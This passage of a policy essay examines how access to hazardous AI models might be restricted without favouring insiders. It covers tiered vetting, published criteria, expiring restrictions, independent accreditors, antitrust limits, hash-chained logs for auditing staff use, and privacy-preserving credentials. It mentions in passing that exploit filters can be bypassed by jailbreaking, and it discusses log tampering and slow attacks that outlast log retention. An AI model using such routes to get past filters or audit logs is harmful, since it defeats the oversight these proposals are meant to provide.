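More institutions joined the research after 2002 and collaborated more with each other, although the researchers had expected a few approved institutions to become gatekeepers. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in some anthrax research. New scientists entered the field, though many soon left. This is the best evidence here that strict vetting doesn't have to concentrate a field. But the government was paying newcomers to enter while it made entry harder, so an AI program that imposes the checks without the money could have a different result.

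It is harder to say how much misuse the rules prevented. Laboratories reported no thefts from 2004 to 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. But thefts might have been rare without the rules, and people with some training can isolate many of the listed germs from nature. Investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a federal laboratory, so a list of approved places would not have stopped that attack. The government later added closer checks on staff who handle the 13 most dangerous agents.

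### Why these studies can't show lasting power

Most of these studies measure what changes on the day access disappears, which captures short-term gains such as a bug closed sooner or a forecast issued on time. They don't show whether someone who had the tool first stays ahead after everybody has it. Kreitmeir and Raschky followed programmers for four days after the ban, and Hua's data on Fable users end two weeks after the model came back, which is hardly enough time for a company to win or lose a market.

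The loss of Fable is also weak evidence about the effects of a head start. When Fable went offline, its users kept everything they had already learned or built with it, and their competitors lost access the same evening. A lasting advantage would have to come from months in which one firm had the model and its rival did not.

Two of the cases have longer records. The pathogen data cover years but measure papers and partnerships, not money or political influence. The short sellers had early access for years, but to study their power, researchers would have to track their profits and market share after 2022, when ordinary investors got a similar tool.

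Glasswing could eventually show whether early access gives firms a lasting advantage or only a temporary one. Its partners had Mythos from the spring of 2026, while many of their competitors could not apply until October. If the partners' share of new security contracts rose in between, compared with similar firms that had to wait, and is still higher at the end of 2027, early access will probably have given them a lasting advantage.

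## Which access rules could limit misuse without favoring a few?

Developers and governments have to write access rules now, before the end of 2027, when they could learn whether Glasswing's partners kept their advantage. They can at least avoid giving insiders a larger advantage than the danger requires. Most ideas for doing this already exist in a company's program or in a proposal, but each has drawbacks and some conflict.

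### Restricting a skill or a whole model

If a model is dangerous mainly because it can write exploits, its developer can filter out requests for exploits and leave the rest of the model open to everyone, as Anthropic does with Fable. Vetted users then have an advantage in security work but not in accounting or law. The developer has to run the filter because it sees the requests and controls the model. The model can still write exploits if someone jailbreaks it, and the filter also blocks some harmless work.

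*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* takes the opposite approach. Its authors, Toh and Jain, would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales: capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the stakes of the field it works in (*D*), and its declared purpose and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest rating sets the tier for the whole system:

*T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)*

A model that rates 2, 3, 1 and 2 therefore belongs in Tier 3, which only vetted organizations can use. A developer can't get a lower tier by saying that the model is for schools. Autonomy counts heavily, so a model that can work for long periods and has authority to act outside the conversation moves toward Tier 3 even if its other abilities are modest.

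This rule is hard to game, but it can close a whole model to the public because of one dangerous skill. Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and they hope a broad Tier 2 will limit the damage. Closing the whole model made sense for Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic had no filters it trusted. Once filters work reasonably well, the rule would add little safety while giving vetted organizations an advantage in every kind of work. The rule would do less harm if regulators rated the filtered version of a model as a separate system.

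### Criteria that applicants can read

Published criteria make favoritism harder because rejected applicants can compare themselves with the criteria and with the applicants who were accepted. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for the trusted partners in Executive Order 14409. The criteria would be "function-based", which presumably means they would depend on what an organization defends and not on its size or contacts.

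The proposal also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which describes an earlier program, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, that never published clear membership criteria. CISA set it up in 2021 to bring government and industry together. Its first members were largely big cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join. Five of the nine companies that Liu names (Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks) were also among the eleven partners Anthropic named in April 2026. The overlap suggests that an organizer without written criteria will start with the companies it already knows, though it doesn't prove favoritism, since those five protect a great many people.

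Liu wants NIST to collect public comments before it sets criteria. That could take months, and developers now release strong models every few weeks. NIST could publish temporary criteria immediately and replace them after the comment period.

Applicants who are refused access also need to know why. The provider could tell them which criterion they failed to meet, do so by a fixed deadline, and let a different organization hear appeals. At present, Anthropic and OpenAI review their own decisions. Naming a public criterion reveals little, but explaining how a reviewer spotted a false document would help forgers. If the evidence is secret, a lawyer with a security clearance could examine it on the applicant's behalf, as special advocates do in some British courts.

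Other safety regulators already work more openly. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits all involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or outside experts can eventually examine. Drug regulators can base their criteria on decades of trial methods, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure how much a model would help a criminal. Even good criteria for AI will therefore leave much to judgment.

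### Restrictions that end unless somebody renews them

An expiry date on a restriction keeps a head start from becoming permanent. A developer could announce that a restriction will lapse after six months unless the developer publishes reasons for renewing it. Open-weight models take about that long to catch up at hacking.

The restriction could end when an open-weight model matches the restricted model on an agreed test, rather than on a fixed date, because the time open models take to catch up varies. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Choosing the test is difficult because GLM-5.3 looked closer to the frontier on some tests than on others. A developer that profits from restricted access could pick a test the open model fails, so an outside tester should choose the test in advance.

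Letting restrictions on dangerous biology lapse automatically would be reckless, since defenders can do little with a six-month head start. It would be safer to set review dates, so that the restriction stays in force but someone has to defend it in public twice a year.

### Who should do the accrediting?

A security firm that wants both Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models must now pass two sets of checks. An independent accreditor could check the firm once, and both developers could rely on the result. This would save small applicants time and make it harder for a developer to favor its best customers. But one mistaken refusal could then block a firm from both developers' models, and one stolen credential could give access to several models. Having two or three accreditors would reduce the harm from a mistaken refusal but not from a stolen credential.

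Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers and oversee access. A standards organization would publish the criteria for use across borders, as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the internet's technical rules. Neither kind of body can force a developer to comply unless a government or a contract gives it that power.

The NSA director helps set the classified hacking benchmark and then decides alone which models meet it. Liu's other recommendation is that the Defense Department assign the testing of models to federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A developer would volunteer a model, and a center would test it on isolated computers, keep the full logs and report whether it exceeds the threshold. The NSA director would still make the final decision.

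The Federation of American Scientists estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even the highest figure is less than the $100 million in credits that Anthropic promised Glasswing's partners. The centers have the advantage of not relying on AI companies for money, but they depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, and their reports would be classified. They could catch a technical mistake, but they would give little reassurance to a company that suspected political interference.

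Private evaluators have a conflict of interest if the developer pays them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed in June that large developers hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, under a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. Assignment matters because an evaluator that depends on being chosen again has a reason to be lenient.

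Few suitable organizations exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published in June was much more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessments. Policymakers would have to develop most of these methods, thresholds and institutions themselves.

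### Places for small defenders and outside researchers

Even fair criteria can exclude people who lack money or staff. A program could reserve places for small infrastructure operators, independent researchers and public-interest groups. If it reserved 40 of 200 places and gave each recipient $100,000 in credits, the credits would cost $4 million. A lottery among qualified applicants would keep lobbying from influencing who gets the places.

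Forty reserved places would cover a large share of academic security labs but very few of the thousands of small water systems. Reserved places therefore suit researchers better than utilities, which mostly need someone to run the model for them and help install the fixes. Small organizations also tend to have weaker security, so each place adds some risk that a criminal will steal an account.

Toh and Jain would require structured access for auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) in both of their upper tiers. The developer shouldn't be able to revoke a researcher's access for publishing an embarrassing result, no matter who pays for that access. A foundation or public research agency could choose the researchers. The developer could still suspend an account for misuse, but would have to give its reasons.

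### Equal terms for competitors

A provider can also use a security check as an excuse to exclude a rival. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* reports that every major model provider has a policy that lets it disconnect developers of competing apps. Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude this way. Brookings suggests nondiscrimination rules as a remedy. Under such a rule, everyone who meets the same criteria would get the same model on the same day at the same price, and a competition regulator would hear complaints.

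A developer required to serve its competitors would lose some protection against distillation, because they have the most to gain from copying its model. It could still cap the number of answers per customer, as long as the same cap applied to everyone. Unequal treatment can also be hard to prove, since a provider might give a rival slower responses and blame a shortage of chips. Brookings thought Congress was unlikely to act and existing antitrust law was unlikely to help.

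However, antitrust law might stop AI companies from agreeing with each other on access rules. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, according to Lawfare, a legal and national security publication. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. A shared list of banned users would stop a ransomware gang from trying one developer after another, but it would also let the leading companies jointly shut out a startup.

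Legal uncertainty already seems to affect what companies do. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already public, and Lawfare suggests they may have feared regulators' attention. The International Center for Law and Economics cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about distillation but weren't sure how much they could lawfully share.

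According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, would deny legal protection to agreements on prices, output or dividing up customers, and to "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification". A joint requirement for phishing-resistant logins should pass that test, but one that applicants have a billion dollars in revenue should not.

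Agreements to slow down are riskier because they limit output. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to another Lawfare article. If Congress instead required every company to wait, each could obey without making a deal with its rivals.

### Rules for the developer's own staff

Rules that cover only customers leave out the developer's own employees, who have the greatest advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would cover them. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model for dangers including hacking, biological risks and loss of control.

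The government could block a release, or stop a company from training a model or using it internally. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process". Anthropic did not get such a process when the Commerce Department restricted Fable in June. Lifland (2026) supports the blocking power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

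Amodei also wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a much stronger model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen it. As worded, the rule would still let the developer sell the model to customers for ordinary work during the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

Lifland has forecast how much these waits would slow AI progress, though the forecasts are very uncertain. If the 60- to 90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland considers the idea promising but wants a much longer wait.

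Someone has to check that staff follow the access rules. Amodei would give outside evaluators inside each company roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators would need to distinguish an engineer using the new model to fix a billing page from one using it to speed up training, even though both may work in the same codebase. Good logs would help, and each entry can include a hash of the previous one so that deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain. An evaluator who keeps a copy of the latest hash can then detect the change. The chain can't reveal use that nobody logged, so the company also has to prevent staff from running the weights outside the logged system.

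*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. The higher levels would cost more and require deeper access, so they make the most sense for models that the public can't examine at all.

The same rules should apply to governments. An intelligence agency that runs a model on its own classified computers won't send its logs to Anthropic, and probably shouldn't. An inspector general or a congressional committee could inspect them instead. This is weaker than public oversight, but at least the officials who use the model wouldn't keep the only record.

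### Would these rules protect the companies that propose them?

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of testing and evaluators, but that the plan doesn't work at all for the many small custom models businesses use. Identity checks at cloud companies raise the same problem, because their fixed costs are harder on small providers.

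Amodei's proposals cover frontier companies, so for now they shouldn't apply to a business that adapts a small model. That could change, because Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time. Its June framework would eventually base thresholds on capability instead of computing power. The rules would then cover smaller developers, which would strengthen Sacks's objection. Exempting those developers would also be harder, because their models would by then be dangerous.

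The effect of the waiting period depends on which model a new one must be "significantly greater" than. If it means greater than any existing model, only the leader waits and its rivals catch up. If it means greater than the company's own previous model, every company waits and their ranking stays much the same. A legislator worried about capture should prefer the first version, though it would let a company in second place advance without delay.

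In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) objected to Anthropic setting the terms of its own regulation while it was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Some of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his proposals to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company looking only for protection would be unlikely to propose those terms. But careful wording can't remove the conflict of interest Karpf described, so Congress should still get its thresholds from people the labs don't pay.

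Vague rules don't prevent capture either. Liu also uses "capture" to describe the present system, in which the government can pick winners from applicants who have never seen the criteria.

### Proving less about yourself

Stricter checks usually mean that more companies collect passports and selfies. A digital credential can reduce this. A government office or bank checks a person's documents once and signs a set of facts about them. The person's phone can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show an AI company that a trusted issuer signed one of those facts, for example that the person is an adult. The proof doesn't reveal anything else, such as their name or birth date.

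The phone can also create a different code for each company. If Anthropic bans someone, it can recognize their code when they try to open another account. OpenAI sees a different code, which protects the person's privacy but prevents the companies from using a shared list to identify banned users. A trusted third party could hold the key that links the codes and use it only under a court order, but the key would be a very attractive target for thieves.

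Credentials don't show what somebody intends to do, and a criminal can buy or borrow one. A refugee without a passport may not be able to get one at all. Credentials also do little for the highest tiers, where applicants must show a track record that identifies them anyway. Somebody who proves only that they work for a water utility may still identify themselves by uploading its network diagram. Credential checks would be most useful for the lower tiers, but Anthropic doesn't currently accept digital IDs.

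### A water utility and a security vendor

In this hypothetical example, a water utility and a security vendor both want access to a restricted model that finds software flaws. The utility serves 20,000 people and has one computer technician, and the vendor protects 5,000 organizations. The dates below are invented, though the first column loosely follows Glasswing.

| | Invitation list | Open accreditation |
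|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Starts on day 0, because the developer knows it | Applies and starts on day 30 |
| Utility | Gets no invitation, can buy a product built on the model from day 150 | Starts on day 45, for its own systems only, with an approved firm running the model |
| Logs | The developer decides what to keep and who reads it | The developer records the user, the system scanned and any flagged requests, and an outside auditor reads a sample |
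| Objections | The utility can write to the developer, which need not answer | Either applicant can appeal a refusal, and a rival vendor can challenge the criteria |

Under accreditation, the utility gets help 105 days sooner, but the vendor starts 30 days later, so its 5,000 customers lose a total of 150,000 days of protection (5,000 × 30). If a day of protection is worth the same to every organization, accreditation does more good than the unfair list only if it helps at least 1,429 utilities like this one (150,000 ÷ 105).

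A mixed design does better than either. The developer could admit the vendor on day 0 with full logging, then revoke its access if it hasn't passed accreditation by day 60. The utility would still start on day 45. But a rival vendor would still be 30 days behind and could fairly complain. The developer might reduce the first vendor's advantage by barring it from selling products built on the model until its rivals have had time to apply.

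The utility's technician would still have to install the fixes, perhaps on pumps that can't stop during the day. Without money for that work, the utility could find more flaws without fixing any more of them.

### Conflicts that no design removes

An impostor can use any guidance that shows honest applicants how to qualify. If the rules require a business registration at least a year old, a gang can buy an older dormant company. Reviewers can keep some checks unannounced, such as calling a former client, but an honest firm may then fail a test it couldn't prepare for.

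Outside audits have a similar problem, because an evaluator who sees enough to judge whether a company is speeding up its research also sees methods that a competitor would pay for. Anthropic redacted METR's report for this reason. Congress could bar evaluators from working for a competitor for a year or two afterward, but few people have the skills for the job, and fewer would accept it with that restriction.

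Logs are also dangerous because a complete record of a vendor's work with the model would list its customers' unrepaired flaws. Deleting the record quickly is safest for those customers, but auditors want to keep it longer because an attacker can spread a break-in over months. Anthropic's 30-day limit for Mythos-class traffic falls between the two, and a slow enough attack could outlast it.
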